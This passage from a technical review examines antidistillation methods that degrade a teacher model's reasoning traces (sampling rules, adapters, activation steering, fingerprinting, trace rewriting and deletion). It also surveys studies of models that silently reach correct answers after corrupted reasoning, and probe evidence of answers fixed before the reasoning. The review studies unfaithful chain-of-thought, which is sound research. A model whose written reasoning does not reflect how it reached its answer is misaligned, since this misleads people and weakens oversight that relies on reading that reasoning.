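The ADS traces are longer than ordinary ones, but about 41 percent of their tokens are repetition. Without that repetition, the average ADS trace has about 900 tokens, compared with about 1,300 for an ordinary trace.

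A trace counts as degenerate here if one token appears at least ten times in a row, or if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats. This test detects repetition but can miss other kinds of incoherence. The painter trace with the XML and the refusal would almost certainly not count as degenerate, because "fiber" never appears close to ten times in a row and most of the text is the clean solution. The share of traces with incoherent reasoning could therefore be higher than 59.5 percent.

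Half of the ordinary traces also hit the 2,048-token limit, so the limit was too low for many of these problems. Hartman and colleagues take a cut-off trace to be one that never produced a final answer, but this is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. Only 12.3 percent of the ADS traces ended before the limit, yet 36.3 percent had a correct answer. So at least 24 percent of the ADS traces hit the limit and still had an answer scored as correct, which is about two thirds of all the correct answers. Either the teacher had already written an answer before it started to loop, or the researchers obtained one by answer forcing, as they did when they tested their students.

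The totals can't show how many correct answers came with degenerate reasoning. About 40 percent of the ADS traces were not degenerate, and in principle every correct answer could be among them. A count of traces that are both correct and degenerate would settle this, and is the number someone building a training set would want most.

Hartman and colleagues were comparing ADS with their own method, which deletes sentences from finished traces, and they chose an ADS setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by almost 20 points. The counts are mechanical and involve little judgement, but they describe ADS at a high strength. A mild setting like the one behind the wallet trace may well do much less damage.

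### Why values of λ don't carry over

On GSM8K, the teacher had almost the same accuracy at the strongest setting in Savani and colleagues' appendix (λ = 0.0065) as at Hartman and colleagues' strongest setting (λ = 0.11), even though the second value is about 17 times as large.

For GSM8K, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 0.052 as a representative setting, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) focuses on values up to 0.107, because the teacher keeps at least 70 percent accuracy in that range.

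| Work | λ | Teacher's accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savani and colleagues | 0.00248 | 82.0% |
| Savani and colleagues | 0.00650 | 28.4% |
| Allouah and colleagues | 0.052 | 82.1% |
| *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* | up to 0.107 | at least 70% |
| Hartman and colleagues | 0.08 | 38.6% |
| Hartman and colleagues | 0.11 | 26.5% |

Savani, Allouah and Hartman all used the same teacher and proxy, so a difference in models can't explain the gaps between their results, but the scale of the gradient and the sampling settings might. The rule multiplies λ by Δ̂, which grows with the size of the gradient g. Summing the held-out loss over tokens instead of averaging it multiplies the gradient by the number of tokens, so the two methods need very different values of λ to get the same effect. Temperature also matters, because τ divides the teacher's term but not the term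 with λ. In the invented example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 cuts the chance of "fiber" at λ = 0.10 from 75 percent to 14 percent. Discarding the least likely tokens before sampling would also change the result.

The same λ can lower accuracy by very different amounts, even within one paper. In Hartman and colleagues' comparison of methods, λ = 0.11 lowered the teacher's accuracy from 88.9 to 26.5 percent on GSM8K but only from 54.7 to 49.2 percent on MATH. In their trace counts, also on MATH with λ = 0.11, accuracy was 36.3 percent. Comparing settings by how much accuracy the teacher loses on the same problems under the same token limit is safer, but even this loss is a poor guide to the state of the text, as the two beetle traces show.

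### Mixing the teacher with a weaker model

Allouah and colleagues looked for a cheaper rule that would leave the text in better shape. They treat distillation as a game, in which the teacher's side picks a distribution over traces that gives a student as little useful material as possible, while staying within a fixed distance of the ordinary distribution. If u(y) is the usefulness of trace y, the best choice has the form

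q(y) ∝ p_T(y) · exp(−λu(y))

Everything now depends on how to measure usefulness. If u(y) is the amount by which a small training step on y would lower the student's loss, this formula gives the principle behind ADS. Allouah and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the gap between the log-probabilities that the teacher and a proxy student give to the trace:

u(y) = log p_T(y) − log p_S(y)

A large gap means that the teacher finds the trace much more natural than the proxy does, so the trace may contain something the proxy has yet to learn. Substituting this into the formula, and writing γ for the strength in place of λ, gives

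q(y) ∝ p_T(y)^(1−γ) · p_S(y)^γ

This is a weighted geometric mixture of the two models, known as a product of experts. Sampling whole traces from it exactly is not feasible, so in practice the rule works token by token:

q(v) ∝ exp([(1−γ) log p_T(v) + γ log p_S(v)] / τ)

At γ = 0 the teacher writes as usual, and at γ = 1 the proxy writes everything.

In the earlier example, the teacher gives the tokens 480, 240 and "fiber" probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the unmodified proxy gives them 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, the mixture gives them 0.84, 0.13 and 0.025 when τ = 1 and γ = 0.65, the value of γ that Allouah and colleagues used on GSM8K.

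"Fiber" stays rare because, at a temperature of 1, the mixture's odds for any pair of tokens fall between those of the two models. The odds of 480 over "fiber" are 90 to 1 for the teacher, 20 to 1 for the proxy and about 34 to 1 for the mixture. A lower temperature only lengthens the odds. ADS has no such limit because it uses the ratio between two copies of the proxy, raised to a power that grows with λ, and can therefore make a token likely even when every model involved gives it a low probability.

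Allouah and colleagues expected less distortion for much the same reason, because the mixture keeps to continuations that are likely under both models. A judging model did rate its traces as easier to check than those from ADS. The rule also takes less computation, since it needs one forward pass through the proxy and ADS needs two. On GSM8K, it took 1.64 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 2.93 times for ADS, and the teacher's accuracy was close to 82 percent with both.

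Less visible damage can make a dataset harder to clean. In the example, the probability of the wrong product, 240, rises from 0.09 to 0.13 because the mixture pulls the teacher towards the weaker model's mistakes. A fluent trace containing 8 × 60 = 240 is much harder to catch than one about fiber and XML.

### Trained adapters and activation steering

ADS and the product of experts both run a second model while the teacher writes. Dao and colleagues train the alteration in advance instead. A language model turns its last layer of internal values, h, into a score for each token, known as a logit, and these scores become probabilities. Their method, CALA, leaves the teacher's weights alone and adds a small trained network A that corrects the scores:

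z = z₀ + δ · A(h)

The ordinary logits are z₀, and δ is a strength between 0 and 1 that the operator can change without retraining. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability before rescaling, so the correction A(h) has the same role as λΔ̂ in ADS.

The method uses a proxy student only to train A. It changes the proxy's weights slightly to make the proxy worse at imitating the teacher's traces, and A learns to shift the teacher towards the tokens this worsened proxy would predict. Other parts of the training loss pull the result back towards the teacher's ordinary distribution. All these comparisons involve only tokens that the models already rank highly. Dao and colleagues added this restriction after the altered teacher sometimes produced repetition and unnatural fragments in early experiments, problems that ADS can also cause.

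Activation steering works further inside the model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, have the teacher solve the same problems twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write in a particular style. They average the internal values at one layer over each response, subtract the normal average from the styled one, and average the differences over all the problems. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction v̂. While the teacher writes, they push its internal values x at that layer in this direction:

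x̃ = x + α · ‖x‖ · v̂

The steering strength is α, and multiplying by the length of x keeps the change proportional to the size of the internal values. The later layers turn the changed values into logits, so steering alters the teacher's token distribution without editing the probabilities directly.

The styles are a stream of informal thoughts, dense technical jargon, a digression into an unrelated problem, and a "dead end", in which the teacher follows a wrong path and then corrects itself. A dead-end trace that works as intended is consistent, because the teacher retracts the wrong result before reaching its final answer. If steering produced the wrong path but not the correction, the student would train on the same kind of text as in the temperature version of the painter trace.

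## Why a correct answer can follow broken reasoning

In the antidistillation trace with the scraps about fiber and XML, the teacher wrote nothing about Noah's paintings before the delimiter and still answered 1,200. A model could do this in at least four ways.

A model that gives a correct answer after broken reasoning could have solved the problem again. The problem is still in the context after the delimiter, so a model with room to write there can return to it and ignore the reasoning. The model could also have repaired the reasoning silently, continuing from it but replacing a wrong value with the right one without mentioning the error. It could have settled on the answer before writing any reasoning, so that damage to the reasoning came too late to change the answer. Or it could have recalled the answer, if its training data included the problem.

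These explanations can look the same in a trace, but they predict different results. If the model solves the problem again, it should fail when the problem is removed from its context. Silent repair is possible only if the reasoning contains something to repair. If the model settled on the answer in advance, that answer should be detectable in its internal values before the reasoning starts. If it recalled the answer, it should fail on new problems.

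### Inserting errors on purpose

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted models' reasoning and measured how often the final answer was still correct. They tested Qwen3-4B and three distillations of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B).

For each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace. The opening had to sound natural, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible step, and stop there without hinting at the error. The researchers placed it right after the opening thinking tag. The model being tested continued from the mistake, ended its thinking on its own, and wrote an answer. A small checking model then separately compared the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer with the answer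 key.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The opening inserted into the model's reasoning contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from this error, calculated that 10 eggs were left and concluded that Janet makes $20. After the closing tag, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs remain and that she makes $18, without mentioning the earlier $20.

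On GSM8K, the R1 models gave a correct answer after a wrong conclusion in 55 to 77 percent of cases and corrected the mistake within the thinking in fewer than 6 percent. So at least nine in ten of their correct answers followed reasoning that still ended in a wrong conclusion. On MATH-500, they gave a correct answer after a wrong conclusion in 41 to 58 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected itself in 43 percent of the GSM8K cases and 82 percent of the MATH-500 cases. It gave a correct answer after a wrong conclusion in 20 percent of the GSM8K cases. For MATH-500, the paper gives two figures for this rate, 10.8 percent in the text and 5.8 percent in a table.

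### What the controls rule out

Phan and colleagues then changed the text around the error. The table shows how often the final answer on GSM8K was correct when the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, or when it stopped at the error.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error inserted, nothing else changed | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
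| Thinking closed straight after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Question masked | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer made to begin "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Rewritten problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |

The rewritten problems test whether models recover by remembering the answers. GPT-5 changed the names, numbers and setting of each GSM8K problem but kept the solution steps. For example, Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges. Recovery stayed about as common for the larger models and became more common for the smaller two. Because the answers were new, memory of the particular answer can't be the main cause. A model could still have learned the general pattern of such a solution, but applying a pattern to new numbers is close to what people mean by solving the problem.

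Phan and colleagues hid the question to test whether models recover from corrupted reasoning by solving the problem from scratch. With only the corrupted reasoning to work from, R1-32B still recovered in two thirds of cases. They conclude that the models don't simply ignore the reasoning and start over.

Their conclusion holds in a narrow sense, since the question was masked and these answers can't have come from rereading it. But in the printed example, the reasoning repeats every number in the problem (the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the $2), and R1-32B's answer uses them to redo the whole calculation. Masking the question therefore leaves another copy of the problem in the reasoning. Masking did reduce recoveries, by about a tenth for R1-32B and a quarter for R1-8B, so some probably do depend on going back to the question.

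The forced opening "Based on my thinking above," is a weaker test. The phrase prompts the model to rely on its reasoning but can't make it do so, and in the printed example R1-32B writes the phrase and then calculates 3 + 4 = 7 as before. The paper describes the effect as slight, which is fair for R1-32B on GSM8K. On harder problems, though, the phrase can prevent a large share of the recoveries. On MATH-500, the recovery rate fell from 58.2 to 32.6 percent for R1-14B and from 53.8 to 32.2 percent for R1-32B.

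Adding "Wait" after the error lowered the GSM8K figures for a different reason. It prompted the models to correct the mistake explicitly, so those cases no longer counted as silent.

### Room to write after the delimiter

Xiong and colleagues edited the conclusions of finished drafts, but their results are also relevant to fresh solutions. In one version, they added a sentence to the end of a draft stating, without explanation, that a different option was correct. When the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation had to answer GPQA questions immediately, its answer matched the added conclusion 77 percent of the time. When it could write an explanation first, its answer matched only 23 percent of the time. The model evidently often rejected the false conclusion while writing the explanation.

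This differs somewhat from solving the problem from the question alone, because the rest of the draft still supported the original option and the model could have returned to it. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, adopted the added conclusion in only 17 percent of cases with an explanation and 12 percent without one.

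### Which errors models recover from

When Phan and colleagues ran the same four models without inserting errors, a correct answer followed a wrong conclusion in at most 1.9 percent of GSM8K traces and 0.4 percent of MATH-500 traces. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise found that misleading reasoning occurs on ordinary prompts, but rarely.

Most of these traces contained no error to recover from, so the recovery rate is more useful when measured only among traces whose reasoning ended wrong. On GSM8K, that works out to between 5 and 11 percent, depending on the model, which is higher than the overall rate but far below the 55 to 77 percent for inserted errors.

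Differences in problem difficulty could entirely explain why the models correct inserted errors more often than their own. When a model makes an error by itself, it usually finds the problem hard, so a second attempt is likely to fail too. GPT-5, however, inserted errors into every problem, including the many that the models could easily solve. This explanation is simpler than the one Phan and colleagues suggest, which is that the models don't use their ability to catch mistakes unless someone inserts one.

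This matters for altered decoding, which causes errors even on problems the teacher can normally solve. The rates for inserted errors are probably the better guide for those traces.

The type of error also affects whether a model recovers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar, earlier experiment in which researchers changed single numbers in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They read the continuations by hand and sorted the recoveries into open ones, where the model pointed out the error, and silent ones, where it didn't. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. They also recovered more often when the researchers had scrambled ten characters in the text before the error, though this left the logic intact. With large errors or scrambled text, GPT-4 made more open recoveries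 and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made more silent ones.

GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors, where the right number appeared earlier in the question or the solution. The swapped quantities in the painter trace are an error of this kind. GPT-4 recovered less often when the error was in a newly calculated number, and least often when the wrong number had already appeared twice.

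### Signs that the model detects the error

Silent repair requires some internal sign that a step is wrong. Phan and colleagues looked for one by comparing runs that reached correct answers after sound reasoning with runs that reached correct answers after corrupted reasoning. They averaged a model's internal values over the answer tokens in each group and called the difference between the two averages the critique vector. When they converted this vector into tokens, the top matches included "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

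Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's internal values raised its accuracy on the corrupted GSM8K problems from 77 to nearly 90 percent. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50 percent. The vector also made all four models slightly better at finding mistakes in written solutions to other problems, by about 2 points on one benchmark. These results are the best evidence that detection is related to recovery. But they can't show that the detection is silent, because the accuracy figures also include answers the model reached by openly correcting itself.

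A second result is harder to interpret. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, to distinguish recovered runs from ordinary ones. It did so almost perfectly, but it also labelled 64 to 68 percent of unrecovered runs as recovered. The paper treats this rate as close to chance. The probe could equally be responding in part to corrupted text, which recovered and unrecovered runs share.

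They therefore trained another probe on corrupted runs alone, and it separated recovered runs from unrecovered ones well, with an AUC of at least 0.88 on GSM8K. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But the probe read the model's internal values while the model was writing its answer. By then, a recovered run already contains a calculation that contradicts its own reasoning, and an unrecovered run does not. The probe may have detected this contradiction rather than the cause of the recovery.

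### Answers fixed before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined models' activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Using 500 training examples per task, they averaged the activations for eventual "yes" answers and for eventual "no" answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

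The probe predicted the models' final answers with an AUC of at least 0.98 when the task was spotting anachronisms or judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and between 0.81 and 0.96 when it was judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For logical deduction, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on deduction, so the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing.

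Cox and colleagues tested whether this direction affects the answer by adding it to the model's internal values at every token it wrote. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same length. Some of the resulting traces supported the new answer with an invented fact, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others had true premises and an answer that didn't follow from them. In one, Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand and then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. A model used as a judge labeled the answer as not following from the reasoning in 148 of 200 sampled flipped traces.

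These inconsistent traces show that steering a model towards an answer can make its answer contradict its reasoning. They do not show that the model had chosen an answer before reasoning. Cox and colleagues point out that they also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the steering may have acted directly on the choice between "(A)" and "(B)".

Another problem with explaining recovery by an answer settled in advance is that such an answer can survive missing reasoning and still change when the reasoning supports a different one. Cox and colleagues also tested the models by replacing their reasoning with other text. An ellipsis in place of the reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Reasoning that argued for the wrong answer changed many more. On anachronisms, where the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of 1.000, misleading reasoning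 overturned 78 percent of that model's correct answers.

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to reason at length. The probe's AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it was above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random direction did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out most of the answer while reasoning. Since the teachers in distillation are usually reasoning models, this result may matter more than the other five.

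### How early a distilled model has its answer

Larger reasoning models sometimes encode their final answers early in their reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, a probe could decode the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before a second model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, where questions take several steps, the probe started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

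Simple linear probes failed at this task, so Boppana and colleagues had to use one that weighs information from all the tokens so far. In the R1 distillations of 7 to 32 billion parameters, unlike in the full model, this probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked for early answers in the 7-billion-parameter distillation and did not find them. A quarter of the way through the thinking, their probe identified the final letter in 29.4% of cases, while always guessing the most common letter would have been right in 26.7%. Over 670 traces, that is a difference of about 18, well within what chance could produce. By the end of the thinking, the probe identified the final letter in 91.5% of cases.

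Han and colleagues do not present this as a refutation. Their probe read a window of 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues' probe read all the text so far. One of the experiment's controls also failed, so they left the experiment's results out of their main claims. A probe can also miss information that is there. On Qwen3-8B, a probe that read all the text so far predicted the model's final answer well above the baseline, even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model got a question wrong, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it was following the model's choice.

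An early reading can also mislead. On a synthetic task, a probe applied to Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned an option it would later reject identified that option 97 percent of the time. It identified the final answer 22 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The answer a probe reads may therefore be only what the model is about to write.

There is little evidence that the 7-billion-parameter distillation, the size and type of teacher used in several of the antidistillation experiments, commits to an answer early. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also supports this. On tasks that call for less formal reasoning, distilled reasoning models often changed their answers after writing out their reasoning, while instruction-tuned models did so less.

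### Distilled models and their base architectures

Distillation on reasoning traces might loosen the link between the text and the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with R1 distillations of the same size and architecture. After each reasoning step, they used the model's internal values to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agree if the model has the answer internally and has written it, or if it neither has the answer nor has written it.

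Agreement changed little. Averaged over the benchmarks, it was 0.005 lower for the distilled model at 7 billion parameters, 0.056 higher at 14 billion and 0.106 lower at 32 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion came from one benchmark, and without it the difference was 0.012.

The kind of disagreement changed more, at least at the largest size. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 57.6 percent of mismatches were steps the model wrote after its internal answer had stopped changing, compared with 37.4 percent in the distilled model. Strong disagreements between the internal reading and the text rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent. At 7 billion parameters, the mix of mismatch types hardly changed. The 14-billion-parameter model is a partial exception because its mismatches per problem also fell, from 24.2 to 14.7.

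The strong disagreements that the paper calls "contradictory states" are cases where the model seems confident of an answer it hasn't written yet, or has written an answer that its internal values don't support. They are not contradictions between the reasoning and the stated answer. The categories also overlap heavily, so the 28.9 percent figure is weak evidence of how many of a distilled model's traces are inconsistent.

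In another experiment from the same paper, Li and colleagues took the steps written after the internal answer had settled and replaced them with text from elsewhere. Final accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps hurt accuracy more. Nonsense late in a trace may therefore leave the answer unchanged because the model no longer relies on that part of the text. Only 5.2 percent of the mismatches the researchers detected were silent corrections, which they identified as a run of disagreements followed by renewed agreement.

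### Matching explanations to altered traces

None of these experiments used traces from altered decoding, so applying them to such traces is a matter of inference.

The fiber and XML trace is the clearest case. Its reasoning contained nothing the teacher could repair, so the teacher almost certainly solved the problem again from the question. If the question were masked, the teacher would have nothing to calculate with, unlike in the example of Janet's eggs.

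The second solution in the temperature version of the painter trace also looks like a fresh attempt. The teacher may have detected the swap first, which is plausible because the swap was a copying error, but the text would read the same either way.

The product of experts could produce fluent traces with one wrong calculation, which are the kind most like those that Phan and colleagues made. In these traces, the teacher may have silently repaired the error or calculated the answer afresh from the numbers in the text, and the existing controls can't tell us which. Changing a number in the question after the teacher has finished its reasoning would help to find out. If the answer followed the new number, the teacher must have gone back to the question.

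The beetle trace from strong antidistillation sampling is harder to explain, because the teacher could not write out a solution between its unfinished calculation and the boxed answer. It may have finished the calculation internally, or it may have recalled the answer, since GSM8K is a public dataset. The rewritten problems are evidence against recall in general, but on those problems the models could write out a solution before answering.

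The explanation that the teacher settled on its answer before reasoning is most plausible when a large teacher answers easy factual questions with a few options. Even badly damaged reasoning could then leave most answers correct, as long as it was incoherent and did not argue for another option. For a 7-billion-parameter teacher working through arithmetic, this is probably the least likely of the four explanations.

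## Treating reasoning and answer differently at the delimiter

An operator who alters a teacher's decoding usually still needs correct answers, since users rely on them. One way to get them is delimiter switching, in which the teacher writes its reasoning under the altered rule, then returns to ordinary decoding for the answer. This improves the answers but not the reasoning, so more traces with bad reasoning can pass a correctness filter.

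### The switching rule

Let p be the teacher's ordinary distribution and q the altered one. A program that switches at the delimiter works like this:

1. Start in reasoning mode, with only the problem x as context.
2. Pick the next token from q in reasoning mode and from p in answer mode.
3. Add the token to the text. In reasoning mode, check whether the text now ends with the delimiter, and change to answer mode if it does.
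4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the teacher ends its response or reaches the token limit.

A closing think tag is easy to check for, but a phrase such as "Final Answer" may take several tokens, so the program has to match text rather than a single token. The teacher also generates the delimiter under q, so the altered rule affects how long the reasoning runs.

With switching, the probability of a trace is

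q(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

If the altered rule applies to the whole output, it is

q(r | x) · q(a | x, r)

The first factor is the same in both, so any given piece of damaged reasoning is exactly as likely with switching as without it.

### Methods that keep altering the answer

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) treats reasoning and answer the same way. Savani and colleagues' algorithm adds the harm estimate at every token and doesn't check for a delimiter. Their sample traces fit this. The wallet trace has sound reasoning, but the stray word "beverage" appears after the closing tag. In the painter trace, the closing tag is followed by "izio-Rpc", a leftover from the XML nonsense before it, and then by a clean solution.

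Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt ADS for a different purpose. They want to find out later whether someone trained a student on the teacher's outputs. A secret key and the last two tokens of the text determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, which changes at every step. The decoding rule has the same form as ADS, with a new term in place of the harm estimate:

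Δ(v) = p_P(v) · (1[v is green] − G)

Here p_P(v) is the proxy student's probability for token v, 1[…] is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and G is the total probability the proxy assigns to green tokens. A student trained on the resulting text should favor green tokens slightly. To test for this, the teacher's owner measures g, the student's average probability of writing a green token over n different contexts. The p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). With 20,000 contexts and an average of 0.51, this bound is about 0.018.

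The term is proportional to the proxy's own probability, so it barely boosts nonsense tokens but can greatly boost a plausible mistake. In the earlier example, the teacher has just written "8 × 60 =" and the proxy gives 480, 240 and "fiber" probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Suppose only 240 is green. Then Δ is 0.134 for 240 and −0.128 for 480. At a strength of λ = 64, the term multiplies the odds of 240 over 480 by about 20 million, which easily outweighs the teacher's preference for 480. If the proxy had given 480 a probability of 0.999 and 240 the rest, the odds would have changed by only 14 percent. At most steps in simple arithmetic, the proxy puts nearly all its probability on one token, which is probably why the teacher can still answer about 80 percent of GSM8K problems correctly at this setting.

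In six of the nine printed samples, the teacher reaches the correct result. The other three are mostly readable but contain wrong numbers. In one of these, Tina earns $18 an hour, with time and a half after eight hours, and works five ten-hour days, so she should earn $990. The fingerprinted reasoning concludes that she earns $237.60, and the text after the closing tag repeats the calculation almost word for word. A correctness filter drops this trace because the answer is wrong, even though the reasoning and answer agree.

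Xu and colleagues compare their method with an older watermark that raises the score of every green token by the same amount. Samples from the older watermark show damage both before and after the tag. In a problem about two large and two small pizzas, the reasoning stops after noting that a large pizza has 16 slices, but the solution still works out the correct total, 48. A correctness filter keeps this trace even though its reasoning implies no answer. In another sample, the reasoning correctly adds two brothers' shares to get $5,250, and the solution boxes that amount but then breaks down into repeated symbols while restating it. Switching to ordinary decoding at the tag would address the second kind of damage, since ordinary decoding seldom falls into such a loop after sound reasoning, but it would not repair the incomplete reasoning in the pizza trace.

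Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), which Pingzhi Li and colleagues published in 2025, changes the teacher's weights instead of its decoding rule. As Hartman and colleagues describe it, DOGe retrains the teacher's final layer to keep the teacher accurate while making a student trained on its outputs worse. They count it, like ADS, among the methods that disturb the distribution at every token. A training loss can mask the answer tokens, leaving out the harmful term for them, which removes the direct pressure to change the answer. Even then, the same retrained layer generates both the reasoning and the answer. Switching at the delimiter would restore the original layer for the answer.

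Dao and colleagues add a trained adapter to the teacher's scores. The adapter's formula does not depend on the delimiter, but an operator could set its strength δ to 0 when the delimiter appears and get ordinary decoding from then on.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay stop style steering after a set number of tokens rather than at the end of the reasoning, which gives the teacher room to return from a long digression. Suppose the cap is 200 tokens. If the reasoning takes 150, the steering continues into the answer. If it takes 400, the second half of the reasoning is not steered directly and may correct the first. Their teacher, Gemma 3 12B, has no built-in thinking block, so stopping at the answer would require detecting a heading or a box.

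Turning steering off at the delimiter would not fully restore ordinary decoding. A language model stores internal values for the tokens it has processed and uses them to generate later ones, so the stored values for the reasoning would carry the effect of steering into the answer. To sample from p(a | x, r) exactly, the program has to discard these values and process the same text again without steering. ADS and fingerprinting don't have this problem because they change only the choice of token.

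### Editing the reasoning after the answer exists

Some methods let the teacher finish its trace in the ordinary way and then edit the reasoning. If T is the editing function, the steps are

r ~ p(r | x),  a ~ p(a | x, r),  r′ = T(r)

The student trains on the edited reasoning r′ followed by the original answer a. The teacher's accuracy stays the same because the edit doesn't change the answer. The answer followed from the original reasoning, so any new contradiction must come from the edit.

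Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, present a method of this kind called PART. It rewrites self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" as plain statements, then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. People can still follow the reasoning in this order, but a student model has a harder time learning from it because it has to write each conclusion before the supporting steps. The self-talk matters because student models give those tokens low probabilities, so the tokens have large gradients in training. Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o for the first rewrites, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do them for about 4 percent extra computation.

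PART changes little of the wording. When Ding and colleagues searched the rewritten traces for pieces of the originals, they found close matches for 91 percent, compared with 18 percent in summaries. Yet training on the rewritten traces instead of the originals lowered students' average score over four benchmarks by 6.1 to 12.5 points, for students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The similarity scores don't prove that the rewritten reasoning still supports the answer, but it probably does in most cases because so much of the text is intact. If so, PART harms students with traces that are correct and consistent, which neither a correctness filter nor a consistency filter would remove.

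Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead of rewriting them. Their method, TARS, looks for sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace. Attention heads are parts of the model that determine which earlier text to draw on, and TARS first finds the heads that repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences. It then scores each sentence by the attention it receives from later text through these heads. Finally, it deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks, then everything else. Within each type, it deletes the highest-scoring sentences first.

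It exempts only sentences that set up the problem or state the final answer. The rest of the solution after the closing tag can be deleted, so the protected part is smaller than the *a* in the equations above.

With k = 10, TARS removed 283 tokens from the average MATH trace, or 21.7 percent, and accuracy was 0.560 both before and after. The match is a consequence of the design and says nothing about the state of the reasoning. Ratings from a judging model, Qwen3 8B, give some idea of that. Hartman and colleagues asked it to rate traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and completeness, and for overall usefulness as examples of good reasoning, without checking the answer. These are the overall ratings for GSM8K:

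| Traces | Overall rating | Answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.89 | 88.9% |
| TARS, k = 10 | 3.12 | 88.9% |
| TARS, k = 30 | 1.06 | 88.9% |
| ADS, λ = 0.18 | 1.35 | 11.4% |

The last two rows have similar ratings, but a correctness filter would drop almost nine in ten of the ADS traces and keep almost nine in ten of the TARS traces. GSM8K solutions are short, so deleting 30 sentences leaves very little reasoning. At the same setting on MATH, where traces are longer, the rating was 2.56.

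Deletion can also make a consistent trace inconsistent. Hartman and colleagues give "Wait, I made a mistake" as an example of an expression of uncertainty, and sentences of this type are deleted first. Suppose a teacher had reached $960 in the painter problem, written that sentence, and then calculated $1,200. Without the sentence, the trace has two totals and no sign that the teacher rejected the first. If the second calculation were also deleted, the reasoning would imply $960 while the answer remained $1,200. PART could cause a milder version of this problem when it rewrites a "Wait", although it is instructed to change only self-talk.

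### Latent reasoning and the return to text

Models that reason in latent space switch to ordinary decoding at a boundary, because their reasoning consists partly or wholly of vectors and their answer has to be text.

In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) have the model produce a vector at each reasoning step and feed it back in as the next input. The program compares each vector with the one that represents the closing think tag. When the two are similar enough, the model stops reasoning and writes its answer token by token. For a model without think tags, the program uses the token that opens a boxed answer instead. In preliminary checks, the similarity usually stayed below 0.2 during the reasoning and rose sharply near the end, so the exact threshold seemed to matter little. Koriagin and colleagues note that they still need to test a full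 range of thresholds.

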